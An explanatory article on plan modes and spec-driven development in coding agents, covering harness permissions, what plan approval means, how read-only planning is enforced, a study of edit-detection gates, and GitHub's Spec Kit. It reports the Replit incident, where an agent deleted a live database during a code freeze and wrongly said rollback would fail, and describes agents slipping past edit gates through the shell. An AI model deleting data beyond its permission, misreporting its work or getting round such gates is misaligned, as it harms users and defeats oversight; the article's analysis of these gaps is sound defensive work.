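# Plan modes and spec-driven development in coding agents

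## Coding agents, plans and approval

A coding agent is a language model that makes repeated tool calls to read, edit and run code in a repository, the folder that holds a software project and its history. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer types a request in ordinary English, and the agent searches the project, changes files, runs the tests and reports back.

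Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent explores the project, writes a plan, and is meant to edit nothing until the user approves. Some tools go further and produce a specification, which states what the software must do and how to check that it does, often with separate design and task documents. Spec-driven development means working from these documents instead of from the chat. In either case, the same model usually writes the plan, carries it out and reports on the result. How much the user's approval achieves depends partly on how the agent works.

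### The loop and the harness

A language model produces text and relies on the software around it to carry out actions such as opening a file. This software, called the harness, supplies the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and applies permissions. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, treats the agent as the loop and the harness as the scaffold around it, while OpenAI's engineers sometimes use "agent" and "harness" interchangeably.

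Bolin (2026) describes the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, facts about the machine and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model answers with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command". The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model answers with a message and no tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

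Every edit passes through the harness, which can refuse it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists four permission modes. In manual mode, the harness asks the user before each file edit and shell command. A looser mode allows file edits and a few common commands without asking. In auto mode, the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, a second program classifies most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. The fourth is plan mode, in which the user judges a whole written plan instead of the many single actions that manual mode presents for approval.

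An agent can also keep a plan that nobody approves. Codex gives its model a tool for updating a task plan, listed alongside the shell and web search. This running to-do list may look just like an approved plan on screen, but an approved plan is the text the user accepted before the agent could edit.

The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call, including both input and output. It is counted in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so a long session fills the window. The harness then compacts the conversation, replacing it with a summary or another shorter version. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can get lost this way, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file. A plan that exists only in the chat can be lost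 in the same way.

A subagent is an agent that the main agent starts for a particular job. In Claude Code, it has its own context window, normally starts without the earlier conversation, and returns a summary when it finishes. The main agent receives only this summary, not the individual files and commands behind it. A harness can give a subagent fewer tools than the main agent, which is one way to build a plan mode.

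### One model, trained on whole tasks

An end-to-end trained agent uses a single model that learned planning and acting together by training on whole tasks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one. Laguna's developers trained the model on tasks drawn from real changes to public repositories, in the same harness that their customers use. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the repository's tests passed at the end and 0 otherwise, with small penalties for faults such as malformed tool calls. The developers ran several attempts at each task and gave each attempt an advantage of $A_i = r_i - b_i$, where $r_i$ is its reward and $b_i$ is the average reward of the other attempts, weighted by length. With four attempts of equal length and one success, the success scores $1 - 0 = 1$ and each failure scores $0 - 1/3 = -1/3$. Training applies an attempt's advantage to every token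 the model wrote during it, making all of them more likely or all of them less likely. Any plan the model wrote therefore gets the same credit as the edits that followed, and none of the reward checks compares the plan with the edits.

In older designs, one component wrote a list of steps and another executed it. In the pure form of this design, only the list passes between them, so a step missing from the list does not happen. An end-to-end trained agent can also write a plan, but the same model then produces each tool call from everything in its context window, where the plan is one of many items.

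Some current systems keep part of the old division. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that hands planning to a subagent called the Planner. The Planner can read files but has no tools for writing to the codebase. Once the user approves its plan, the main agent carries it out with full access to its tools. Both agents are instances of the same program and use the same model unless the user configures a separate one for either, so the division between them is in their permissions.

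Planning ability can also depend on the harness. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model trained in only one harness may come to rely on that harness's prompts to reflect and to stop, and then fail to plan in a harness without them. The harness also affects performance more generally. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports that removing the tools and hooks that had developed alongside a model in training cut its success rate by up to 7.7 percentage points, even though the model itself was unchanged. Findings about planning may therefore not carry over when either the model or the harness changes. Little information is available for some leading products. For example, OpenAI has not published how it trained the agent behind Codex, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out.

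### What the agents can do in late 2026

Coding agents now finish a good deal of professional work without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete tasks from its own researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work; it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

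Agents can do longer jobs when a person steers them. OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, put the limit at well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also found that a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

Benchmarks make agents look more capable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Estimates derived from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. Benchmarks favor tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When the evaluation group METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated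 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

These figures come from research work at one company, and much everyday programming is easier. But they suggest that people still have to step in often, and a plan gives them a set point to do so before there is any code to undo.

### One request, three ways

The developer of a small web application where users log in with an email address and a password might ask a coding agent to add password reset by email.

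Without a plan, the agent starts at once. It reads the login code and finds the function the application already uses to send mail. It adds a database table for reset tokens (random codes for the emailed link), a page that asks for an address and a page that accepts a new password. It writes a test, runs it, fixes what fails and reports that the feature works. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes an even smaller request, for a like button, in which the agent hands back code it has judged to be working and the user checks it by hand. In the password case, if the agent made the links valid for 24 hours, the developer could learn this by noticing the number in the changed code.

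With a plan mode, the agent reads the same files but writes a plan before editing. An OpenDev plan states the goal and its background, names the files to change or add, lists the steps in order, and ends with how to check the result and what could go wrong. The developer reads that links will last 24 hours, changes this to one hour, and approves. The agent can now edit, and the loop runs as before with the plan added to its context. The agent may still find something the plan doesn't cover. Perhaps the existing mail function only sends to confirmed addresses, and some users never confirmed theirs. The agent can then ask the developer, plan again or improvise. In OpenDev, the main agent can call the Planner again when results are unexpected.

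With a full specification, the developer decides more before any code is written. A requirements document might contain the line "When a visitor submits the address of an existing account, the system sends a link that works once and expires after one hour." A design document names the table and the pages, and a task list breaks the work into pieces that refer back to the requirements. The developer reviews these documents, and the agent works through the tasks. The documents can stay in the repository for the next developer or agent to consult. This process requires far more reading than a one-page plan, for a feature that many developers would have let the agent write straight away.

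### Four things an approved plan might do

The developer who approves the password-reset plan might expect four different things from it, and each needs its own evidence.

The plan might prevent edits before approval, which anyone can test by trying to get an edit through while the agent is planning. The result depends on how edits are blocked. Bui's Planner has no write tools, so software outside the model prevents the edits (harness-level enforcement). If a product only tells the model not to edit (instruction-level enforcement), the evidence has to show how reliably the model follows that instruction. Laguna's developers found that reinforcement learning tended to erase a model's adherence to constraints such as tool restrictions unless they trained for it separately. Even if every edit is blocked before approval, that is not evidence of what the agent will do afterward.

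The plan might then constrain what the agent does. Plan compliance is the degree to which an agent's actions match a plan it was given, and one can measure it by comparing the record of tool calls with the plan. If the agent would have chosen one-hour links anyway, a match doesn't show that the plan influenced it. The comparison is informative only when the plan requires something the agent would not have done by itself, such as the developer's change from 24 hours to one.

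The plan might predict the agent's behavior. Predictive faithfulness is how much better a reader can predict an agent's actions after reading its plan than a reader who has not seen it. The comparison is essential because any experienced developer could guess that a password reset needs tokens and a couple of pages, so a plan that lists these can be entirely accurate and give the reader almost no new information. Predicting the agent's behavior is also separate from binding it. An agent's own plan might predict its edits well just because the same model wrote both, while the agent ignores a line that the developer adds. Another agent might follow other people's plans exactly but write plans too vague for a reader to predict anything from them.

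Finally, the plan might show the user every choice that matters. An agent can follow every line of the password-reset plan exactly and still make choices the plan never mentioned, such as whether the page reveals that an address has no account. Comparing the agent's actions with the plan may not reveal these choices, because they may not contradict any line of it. Someone has to list the choices in the finished code and check whether each one is in the plan. They also have to decide which choices matter, which depends on whose application it is. The list would probably be different for a hobby forum than for a clinic.

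## How a plan mode runs from request to approval

A developer using Claude Code can request a password-reset plan by pressing Shift+Tab to cycle through the permission modes to plan mode, or by typing `/plan` before the request to start plan mode for that request. A project can also open every terminal session in plan mode. Anthropic documented these controls in late November 2026, but such details go out of date quickly. In April, Anthropic launched Ultraplan, which drafted a plan in the cloud and let the user comment on individual sections in a browser (Anthropic, 2026). The company has since withdrawn it and removed its option from the approval dialog, according to Anthropic's *Ultraplan is no longer available*.

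### From request to plan in Claude Code

The model can also start plan mode. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists EnterPlanMode, a tool the model may call without permission. A second tool, ExitPlanMode, presents the plan and requires the user's permission, so the model ordinarily can't lift plan mode's restrictions on its own.

While planning, the agent can read files and run shell commands. If auto mode is available, its classifier decides which of these commands may run. Anthropic's *Settings reference* describes a switch that turns off this check, and the user then gets a prompt for every command outside a built-in read-only set.

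The agent can ask multiple-choice questions while planning, such as whether reset links should last one hour or 24. A question stays open until the user answers it, unless the user has set a timeout of one, five or ten minutes. According to Anthropic, when the time runs out, the dialog submits any options the user had already selected, with a note to the model that the user may be away. The model then proceeds on its own judgment. A developer who was away could return to a plan that specifies 24-hour links, with no sign that the agent had asked about them.

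The plan is a Markdown file, which is plain text with simple formatting marks. The programmer Armin Ronacher found no structure in the file beyond its text (*What is plan mode*, 2025). The harness therefore receives a document for people to read, without a separate list of files or steps that software could check later edits against. According to the third-party *Claude Code Settings Cheat Sheet*, Claude Code saves the file by default in a `.claude/plans` folder in the user's home directory, and recent versions name it after the user's prompt.

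When the plan is ready, the model calls ExitPlanMode, and the harness shows the plan and asks how to proceed. The user can press Ctrl+G to change the text in an editor first. The dialog then offers these choices:

- "Yes, and use auto mode" approves the plan and starts the work in auto mode. Where auto mode is unavailable, the option becomes "Yes, auto-accept edits". In a session that the user started with bypass permissions enabled, it switches to a mode with almost no prompts at all.
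- "Yes, manually approve edits" approves the plan, but the user still reviews each edit.
- "No, keep planning" leaves the session in plan mode, and the user says what to change.

An optional setting adds a choice that approves the plan and clears the planning conversation from the context. The written plan then matters more, because the agent no longer has the discussion that led to it. Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan, so a user who wants to leave without approving has to press Esc first.

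### What the agent may do after approval

The first two choices approve the same plan but give the agent very different amounts of freedom. Even the more cautious form of the first choice, auto-accepting edits, lets the agent move and delete files in the working directory without asking.

Auto mode goes further, using a classifier to review most shell commands and network operations. File edits in the working directory skip the classifier, except those to certain protected paths. By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, force pushes (which overwrite a project's shared history) and the removal of tests that guard security behavior. It allows the agent to install dependencies that the project already declares and to push to most branches of the repository, including the default one. If a developer approves the password-reset plan and walks away, the agent could push the feature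 to the main branch before they return.

If the developer tells the agent not to push, the classifier will treat this as a reason to block pushes. But the classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation at each check, so the block may be lost if compaction removes the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

Anthropic has become more comfortable with auto mode over time. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, called it a research preview and recommended isolated environments. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described it as the default on three subscription plans and did not list isolation as a requirement. By late November it was the default on every plan. For many users, then, plan mode is a stricter interval in a session that otherwise runs with few prompts, and approving the plan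 with the first option returns them to auto mode.

### How other products handle the same steps

Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code*, as of November 2026, most clearly separates approving a plan from approving tool actions. When Copilot presents a plan in the VS Code editor, the user can typically implement it, approve it without implementing it, let the agent continue autonomously, or reject it. A separate approval level determines which actions need confirmation. Microsoft also notes that a user can ask an agent in chat for a plan and tell it to wait, but this doesn't change the session's permissions.

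Google's terminal agent, Gemini CLI, is closer to Claude Code. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) announced its plan mode in March 2026, and the mode has been on by default since then. The agent first seeks informal agreement on the approach, then writes the formal plan. According to Google's *Plan Mode*, the user approves the plan and chooses whether to accept edits automatically or manually. If the user edits the plan file or leaves comments in it, the agent revises the plan and presents it again for final approval.

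Gemini CLI can also change models at this point. With automatic model selection, a stronger model writes the plan and a faster one implements it. If the user grants a lasting tool approval during planning, it applies in all modes afterward.

In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the user clicks a button to build the plan. If the result is wrong, Cursor's *Plan Mode* advises reverting the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again, which gives the user a revised plan to approve. In the terminal version of Junie, JetBrains' agent, the user can confirm the plan and have it implemented, or save it and stop. JetBrains' *Plan Mode* shows a typical plan with tabs for requirements, technical design, testing and delivery steps. According to AWS's *Planning agent*, the user of the Kiro command-line tool approves the plan in conversation, then answers a separate yes-or-no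 prompt before the planner hands the whole plan to another agent.

The table compares the main products, with the date of the documentation for each.

| Product | Plan location | Can the user edit it? | Access during the work | Entering and leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic, Nov. 2026) | Plans folder in the home directory by default | Yes, in a text editor | Saved file | Model can enter freely; leaving with a plan needs approval |
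| Cursor (Cursor, Aug. 2026) | Home directory; user can move it to the workspace | Yes, in the file or through chat | Saved file | Cursor suggests the mode; user clicks to build |
| VS Code with Copilot (Microsoft, Nov. 2026) | Session's plan file; user can save a copy | Yes, with inline comments | Plan file, where the session provides one | User selects the mode and approves implementation |
| Gemini CLI (Google, Nov. 2026) | Temporary folder outside the project by default | Yes, with comments | Saved file, or a command that copies the approved plan | Model can request either step; user confirms |
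| Junie CLI (JetBrains, June 2026) | Markdown file on disk | Through feedback; the file also opens in an editor | Saved file and plan view | User turns the mode on and confirms the plan |

The entries for VS Code and Gemini CLI need qualifying. VS Code's older Local harness, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027, has an experimental setting that lets the agent switch to planning by itself. Google's *Gemini CLI planning tools* carries a notice that Antigravity CLI replaced Gemini CLI for unpaid and Google One users in June 2026.

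A saved file lets the user look up the plan while the agent works, but they still have to match it to what the agent is doing. The agent may also need to keep the plan in its context. VS Code's February release addressed this by making plans persist across turns and survive compaction (GitHub, 2026).

### What the user approves

In Claude Code, the user approves a plan by granting permission for one call to ExitPlanMode. The harness then ends plan mode and applies the permission mode that goes with the chosen option. It is less clear whether the user has agreed to a text, a set of actions or a change of permissions, and the difference matters once the plan changes.

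Suppose the developer approves a password-reset plan that uses the application's existing mail function. Halfway through the work, the agent discovers that this function skips unconfirmed addresses. It revises the plan to change the function, but the application also uses that function for newsletters, so the password-reset feature now affects them too.

If approval applies to the plan's text, the developer accepted only the first version, and the agent should present the second for approval. Products don't reliably work this way. In Claude Code, either the user or the model can return to plan mode, where a new plan would need approval, but the model can also continue without doing so. Anthropic has fixed a bug in which plan mode asked for approval again after the user had accepted the plan. The fix makes sense for an unchanged plan, but it doesn't settle how much a plan can change before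 it counts as a new one.

Some products revise the plan during the session. Junie treats it as a "living design document" and updates it when requirements change. In Visual Studio, a different program from VS Code, Copilot keeps a Markdown plan with progress updates, and Microsoft says it revises the plan as it works. These updates keep the document useful, but they can also hide a departure from what the user accepted. If the agent rewrites the mail step and then follows the new version, the final plan will match the final code, so the developer needs a copy of the approved plan to see the difference. Google gives an example script that archives the plan file when Gemini CLI leaves plan mode.

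If approval applies to a set of actions, the harness should allow what the plan contains and stop the agent when it tries something else. Claude Code once did a limited version of this by letting the model request permission for particular kinds of shell command along with the plan. Anthropic notes that Claude Code has ignored these requests since version 2.1.205, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.204 to v2.1.205 Major Updates* (2026) covered in July. Claude Code can now allow actions outside the plan and block actions in it. With auto mode on, the agent can edit the mail function whether or not the plan mentions it, provided the file is in the working directory and outside the protected paths. But the classifier blocks a production deployment by default, even if the approved plan ends with one. A developer who chose manual review can also approve the plan and then refuse every edit in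 it.

The third reading, a change of permissions, fits the software's behavior best. The permission mode the developer chose at approval stays in effect after the agent revises the plan, so the revision by itself triggers no new prompt. But the user can make the same change with Shift+Tab, without any plan, and VS Code's "Approve Plan Only" accepts a plan without executing it. When Gemini CLI runs from an automated script, its policy engine approves the exit from plan mode without a user accepting the plan, and switches to YOLO mode, which lets the implementation proceed without interactive approvals.

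Approval is therefore best defined as a user's acceptance of one version of a plan. In most products, approving a plan also changes what the agent is allowed to do next. If the agent later revises the plan, it keeps those permissions even though the user hasn't accepted the new version. In the password-reset case, the agent may already have permission to change how the newsletters are sent, although the developer agreed only to a plan that left them alone.

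## How read-only planning is enforced

The ban on editing before approval can be an instruction-level rule, which holds only if the model obeys, or a harness-level rule. The harness can check each tool call before running it, or leave editing tools off the model's list. A harness-level rule works even when the model ignores its instructions, but only for the actions the rule covers.

An incident in July 2025 illustrates the weakness of an instruction that no technical control enforces. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building and running applications. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A "code and action freeze" was in effect, which should have ruled out any change to live systems. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed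 that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. Its explanation is unreliable, because it also told him that a rollback would not work, and he then recovered the data. But clearly no software stopped the deletion. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and starting work on a planning-only mode. The separation can protect live data even if an agent disregards a freeze, while a planning mode protects it only from actions that the mode actually blocks.

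### Five designs

Several designs fall between simply telling the model not to edit and fully blocking edits, and products often combine them. The table shows what each design does if the model tries to edit during planning anyway.

| Design | If the model tries to edit | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt telling the model not to edit | The edit goes through, unless a separate permission rule stops it | Everything the agent's permissions allow |
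| Permission check on each tool call | The harness refuses the call or asks the user | Changes through calls that the check doesn't recognize as edits |
| Write tools removed from the model's tool list | The model has no editing tool to call | Any remaining tool that can also write |
| Separate planning subagent without write tools | The subagent has no editing tool to call | The main agent, which keeps its own tools |
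| Operating-system sandbox | The operating system refuses the write, whichever program attempts it | Places the sandbox leaves writable, and any outside services it can reach |

Few plan modes are strictly read-only, because planning usually requires writing one file, the plan itself. If the model writes the plan with its ordinary editing tool, the harness can't remove that tool and has to distinguish edits to the plan from edits to the code. According to xAI's documentation as of July 2026, the harness in its coding agent, Grok Build, rejects every call to an editing tool except on the session's plan file, even if the user has chosen to approve all actions automatically.

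### What stops edits in Claude Code

Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, examined the product as it stood on December 17, 2025. He found that the model kept its tools for writing files during planning, although he had assumed that the file tools became read-only. The harness added a prompt forbidding any edit except to the plan file, then repeatedly reminded the agent that it was in read-only mode. "There is no other enforcement from what I can tell," he wrote.

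In September 2026, Anthropic's documentation stated that the Claude Code harness blocks edits until the user approves a plan. The late November version describes an exception for interactive terminal sessions where bypass permissions, the mode with almost no prompts, is available. In those sessions, according to Anthropic, the model is still instructed not to edit, but any file edit it attempts runs without a prompt. The exception applies even if the user has only made bypass mode selectable and never switched to it. A few safeguards remain, including the user's deny rules and a check on commands that would delete critical directories.

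The two accounts may not conflict. Ronacher's description closely matches the exception, and he writes that he has given Claude Code all permissions "from the very beginning." He doesn't say which permission mode he was using when he inspected plan mode, though. He also recalls that plan mode used to ask him for approval constantly because it didn't inherit his permissions, so the harness was evidently checking some calls then. Anthropic may have added or changed the blocks after December 2025. The sources don't establish which explanation is right. For late 2026, the documentation supports the conclusion that most plan-mode sessions block edits, while some only instruct the agent not to make them.

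The second group could be large. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. That figure dates from August, before auto mode became the default, and Anthropic did not report how many of those sessions used plan mode. A developer who turns on bypass mode to avoid interruptions after approval may not realize that it also removes the block before approval.

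Enforcement works differently in applications that developers build on Claude Code. Anthropic's guide to its Agent SDK, the toolkit for such applications, says the harness first runs any hooks, which are scripts that can block a call. It then applies, in order, deny rules, rules that require asking first, the permission mode and allow rules. If none of these determines whether the call can run, the harness leaves the decision to a function written by the application's developer. In plan mode, an ordinary edit to a source file reaches this function even if an allow rule or a hook would have approved it. The harness therefore guarantees that the application gets to decide, but the edit still happens if the developer's function approves everything.

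Blocking the main agent from editing files is also of limited use if it can hand the edit to a subagent. In Anthropic's SDK, subagents inherit plan mode from the main session, even if the developer configured them to accept edits automatically. xAI warns that in Grok Build, the parent's plan mode doesn't restrict edits by subagents, and that the mode covers the editing tools but not the shell.

Plan modes don't always work as documented. In a 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, a reply from the company's side called this a known, occasional issue. In another thread, *System is making changes in Plan mode*, a reply confirmed that the agent should write no code before the user clicks Build, and treated the report as a regression (a fault in something that used to work). Neither reply gives a cause. The model may not have followed an instruction, or a software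 check may have failed. A few user reports aren't enough to tell how often this happens.

### Removing the write tools

Continue, a coding assistant that runs inside a code editor, filters the model's tool list in plan mode. According to its documentation as of December 2025, the agent can read files, search the project, view changes and fetch web pages. It can't create, edit or delete files or use a terminal, so even a model that ignored its instructions would have no built-in tool for changing the code.

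Removing the terminal closes the widest gap, but it also stops the agent from running tests. An agent planning the password-reset feature couldn't use the existing tests to check whether the mail function works, so it would have to plan from reading alone.

Continue's plan mode also has a gap, because the agent keeps all of its MCP (Model Context Protocol) tools, which connect it to outside services. Some of these tools only look things up, but others might update a database or close a ticket. Continue's built-in tools are therefore read-only in plan mode, but whether the agent can make changes through MCP depends on which tools the user has connected. Claude Code's SDK treats MCP tools differently during planning if their server marks them as read-only, but this relies on the server to label them accurately.

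OpenDev's Planner, the planning subagent without write tools, replaced an earlier design that switched modes. Bui explains that the main agent originally had four planning tools: one to enter plan mode, one to leave it, and two to create and edit the plan. Sometimes the agent failed to leave plan mode, and the session stayed read-only until a person intervened. In the new design, the main agent starts the Planner as a subagent, receives the location of the finished plan, and calls a single tool to show the plan to the user. The session can't get stuck in plan mode because the main agent no longer switches modes. The Planner can also run alongside other subagents, such as one that explores another part of the code.

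Bui argues that leaving a tool out is safer than checking each use of it, since the Planner can't attempt a write with a tool that isn't in its list. This restricts the Planner but not the main agent, which stays in its normal mode with full access throughout. The design relies on the main agent to start the Planner, present the plan and wait for an answer. If the main agent edited the login code instead, only OpenDev's other protections could stop it, such as its approval prompts and any hooks the user had set up. The old design restricted the agent that would do the editing, but sometimes failed to lift the restriction.

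### When a command is read-only

Editing tools are easy to classify because each has one purpose. A shell is harder because it runs other programs, so the same tool can list a folder or delete it. The harness can check the text of a command before running it, but the effect depends on what those programs do. Even a command that runs the test suite can have side effects, because the tests are code from the project. Tests for the password-reset feature might write temporary files, add rows to a test database or send an email.

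Whether Claude Code treats a command as read-only can depend on the command's options as well as its name. For example, `which` normally just reports where a program is on the machine, but on November 6, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to ask for permission before running it with unusual options.

When auto mode's classifier reviews commands during planning, it mainly checks by default for damage, leaks and actions outside the user's environment. Its default rules normally allow local file operations in the working directory, so it can approve a command that changes a file. Its approval is therefore weaker evidence that nothing changed than a block on writing would be.

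Folder rules have a similar limit. In the SDK, a rule that denies edits to a folder covers Claude's file tools and some recognizable shell commands. But Anthropic warns that it doesn't cover a script that opens the files itself, and directs developers to the operating system's sandbox if they need stricter enforcement.

"Read-only" can mean that the agent won't use its editing tools, that no file in the repository will change, or that nothing will change anywhere. Grok Build promises only the first, but the Replit user needed the third.

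### Four ways to recognize an edit

Thupakula (2026), in *Before the First Edit?*, measured how much the choice of rule matters. The study concerns harnesses that give an agent a plan just before its first edit. When the agent makes a request that looks like an edit, the harness holds it, asks the same model for a short plan, and lets the agent choose its next action again after reading the plan. No user approves anything, but the harness faces the same problem as a plan mode: it has to recognize an edit before it happens. Thupakula defined four rules, or gates, for doing this:

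- The editor gate holds only calls to the two editing tools.
- The marker gate also holds shell commands that contain any of nine fixed pieces of text associated with writing.
- The capability gate holds every call to an editing tool or the shell, because the shell is able to write.
- The all-requests gate holds everything except the agent's signal that it has finished.

Thupakula tested three of the gates on 39 constructed actions, 13 kinds in each of three Python projects. Comparing the files before and after each action showed that 24 changed the project's source code and 15 did not.

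| Gate | Source changes held (of 24) | Other actions held (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | 3 | 6 |
| Marker | 9 | 9 |
| All requests | 24 | 15 |

The comparison did not include the capability gate, but the gate would also have blocked all 39 actions, because each used either an editing tool or the shell.

The marker gate did badly because the text of a command doesn't reliably show what the command will do. The gate missed 15 of the 21 source changes made through the shell, and it held three commands that rewrote a file with identical contents. Checking whether a command succeeded wouldn't have solved the problem, because one kind of command changed the source despite reporting an error. Thupakula chose these actions to be difficult, so 3 out of 24 is not an estimate of how often an editor gate fails in ordinary use. The result does show that a harness can block every forbidden call to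 its editing tools and still miss most of the changes in a particular set.

Thupakula also applied the gates to 19 shell commands from published records of agents at work. Each command was selected because identical reads of a source file just before and after it returned different text. The editor gate would have held none of the commands, the marker gate eight, and the capability gate all 19. But the capability gate would also have held all 38 of the surrounding reads, because these agents used the same shell for reading and writing. It can hold writes without also holding reads only if the harness provides separate tools for the two. A plan mode can't just refuse every request, since the agent has to read the code to plan.

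An agent can unintentionally bypass a gate that covers only some tools. Thupakula examined 500 published runs from PAUSE in a harness called Pi. PAUSE supplies a plan when the agent first calls an editing tool, but this step never triggered in 239 runs, 136 of which ended with a change to an existing Python file. In 90 of those 136, a call to the editing tool had failed before the agent ran a shell command that appeared to write to the same file. Most of the errors concerned the format of the call, so the agents were probably just trying to finish the job another way. A plan mode that refuses an edit also returns an error, and a model that mistook the refusal for a technical fault might respond similarly.

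In Thupakula's live runs with small open models, the plan came before the first observed code change in every run that changed code (23, 13 and 15 runs across three experiments). The result is weak evidence about shell commands, because every first change went through an editing tool. The last two experiments also had fewer than the 20 code-changing runs Thupakula had set as a minimum. The constructed actions are better evidence about other agents because whether a gate holds a command depends on the gate's rule, not on the model that wrote the command.

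### A barrier outside the agent

With a sandbox, the harness doesn't have to guess a command's effect from its text. The operating system limits which files a program can write, whether the program is an editing command, a script or a test suite. Thupakula similarly concludes that scanning commands can't guarantee that a plan comes before every change. To guarantee this, a harness would have to hold every tool that can write, restrict the shell until the plan arrives, or place a write barrier outside the tools.

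Whether a sandbox keeps planning read-only depends on how it is set up. Claude Code's sandbox also has to support the work after the plan is approved, so it doesn't make the repository read-only. Anthropic notes that commands inside it can still delete the working directory. Unless the user turns on a strict setting, the agent can also retry a command outside the sandbox, subject to the session's permission rules. In plan mode without the classifier's review, Claude Code asks before running commands outside its read-only set, even if the user normally lets sandboxed commands run automatically.

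Blocking writes to files also wouldn't have protected Lemkin's database if the agent could still reach it over a network. Protecting outside services requires limiting the agent's connections or withholding passwords and keys. Claude Code's sandboxed commands have no network access by default, which provides part of this protection. For the password-reset feature, the developer could also run the planning session on a disposable copy of the repository, with no credentials for the live database or the mail service. The agent could then run the tests, and any stray edit would stay in the copy.

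## How spec-driven tools turn requirements into tasks

A plan mode usually gives the user one document to approve. Spec-driven tools split the same material into a series of documents. The agent writes each one from the one before, and the user can correct it before the next step. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, its September 2025 announcement of Spec Kit, argues that the extra work is justified because short requests leave so much out. A request to "add photo sharing to my app" makes the model guess at potentially thousands of requirements, and the user may not discover the wrong guesses until late in the work.

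### Specifications, plans, prompts and tests

The word "spec" has no settled meaning. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, the software engineer Birgitta Böckeler (2025) defined it as one or more structured documents that describe in ordinary language how software should behave and guide a coding agent. She distinguished specs from general context files, such as architecture descriptions, which apply to every session in a codebase. She had also heard people use "spec" to mean little more than a detailed prompt.

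In the password-reset example, the prompt is the developer's request to add password reset by email. The specification adds checkable behavior, such as a link that expires after one hour. The plan covers how to build this, perhaps with a database table that records when the system sent each link. A test is code that opens a link after 61 minutes and fails if the link still works. Piskala's practitioner guide *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) also separates the specification (what to build) from the plan (how to build it).

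In practice, specifications overlap with prompts and tests. The agent reads a specification as part of its prompt, and Piskala calls specifications "super-prompts". A specification can also be a test. In behavior-driven development, an older practice, people describe a feature in short scenarios of the form "given this situation, when this happens, then expect that", and a program such as Cucumber runs the scenarios against the software.

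GitHub's *What is Spec-Driven Development?* calls Spec Kit's specifications "executable" too, but here the word means that a model reads the document and writes code from it. Unlike a Cucumber scenario, which fails when the software does the wrong thing, a Markdown specification can't be run as a test, so someone has to write tests from it or compare it with the code.

### The steps in Spec Kit

Spec Kit is an open-source collection of templates and scripts, with a command-line program that installs them in a project. According to GitHub's *Spec Kit*, the tool works with more than 30 coding agents and reached version 1.0.0 a year after its first commit. It supplies the prompts, the document formats and the order of work, but the agent's own harness decides which edits may run.

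The full process in GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* has nine steps, and the user starts each with a command:

1. Constitution: the user sets principles for the whole project, usually once.
2. Specify: the agent turns a description of what to build, and why, into a specification. Technical choices wait until later.
3. Clarify: the agent asks about vague points and adds the answers to the specification.
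4. Plan: the user names the technologies and constraints, and the agent writes the technical design.
5. Checklist: the agent lists checks on the requirements themselves, such as whether they are complete, and a reviewer ticks those that pass.
6. Tasks: the agent breaks the design into tasks, ordered by which depend on which.
7. Analyze: the agent looks for conflicts, gaps and ambiguities across the specification, plan and task list, and reports them without changing any file.
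8. Implement: the agent carries out the tasks. If the checklist has unticked items, it asks the user before starting.
9. Converge: the agent compares the code with all three documents and adds a task for each gap. The user repeats the last two steps until no gaps remain.

For a smaller feature, GitHub suggests a shorter path without the clarify, checklist and analyze steps.

Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) describes the constitution as a set of non-negotiable principles. GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* gives the example that every database migration (a change to the database's structure) must include a rollback plan. Under this rule, the plan for password reset should explain how to remove the new table of reset tokens. GitHub advises teams to write down only rules they already follow or have agreed to adopt, because unrealistic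 ones produce noise in later steps.

In an existing project, the specification describes the next change and what that change must leave alone. The developer working on password resets could write that newsletters must still go only to confirmed addresses. An agent that later changed the shared mail function for everyone would then contradict the specification. Without that line, the agent would decide for itself whether to change how newsletters are sent.

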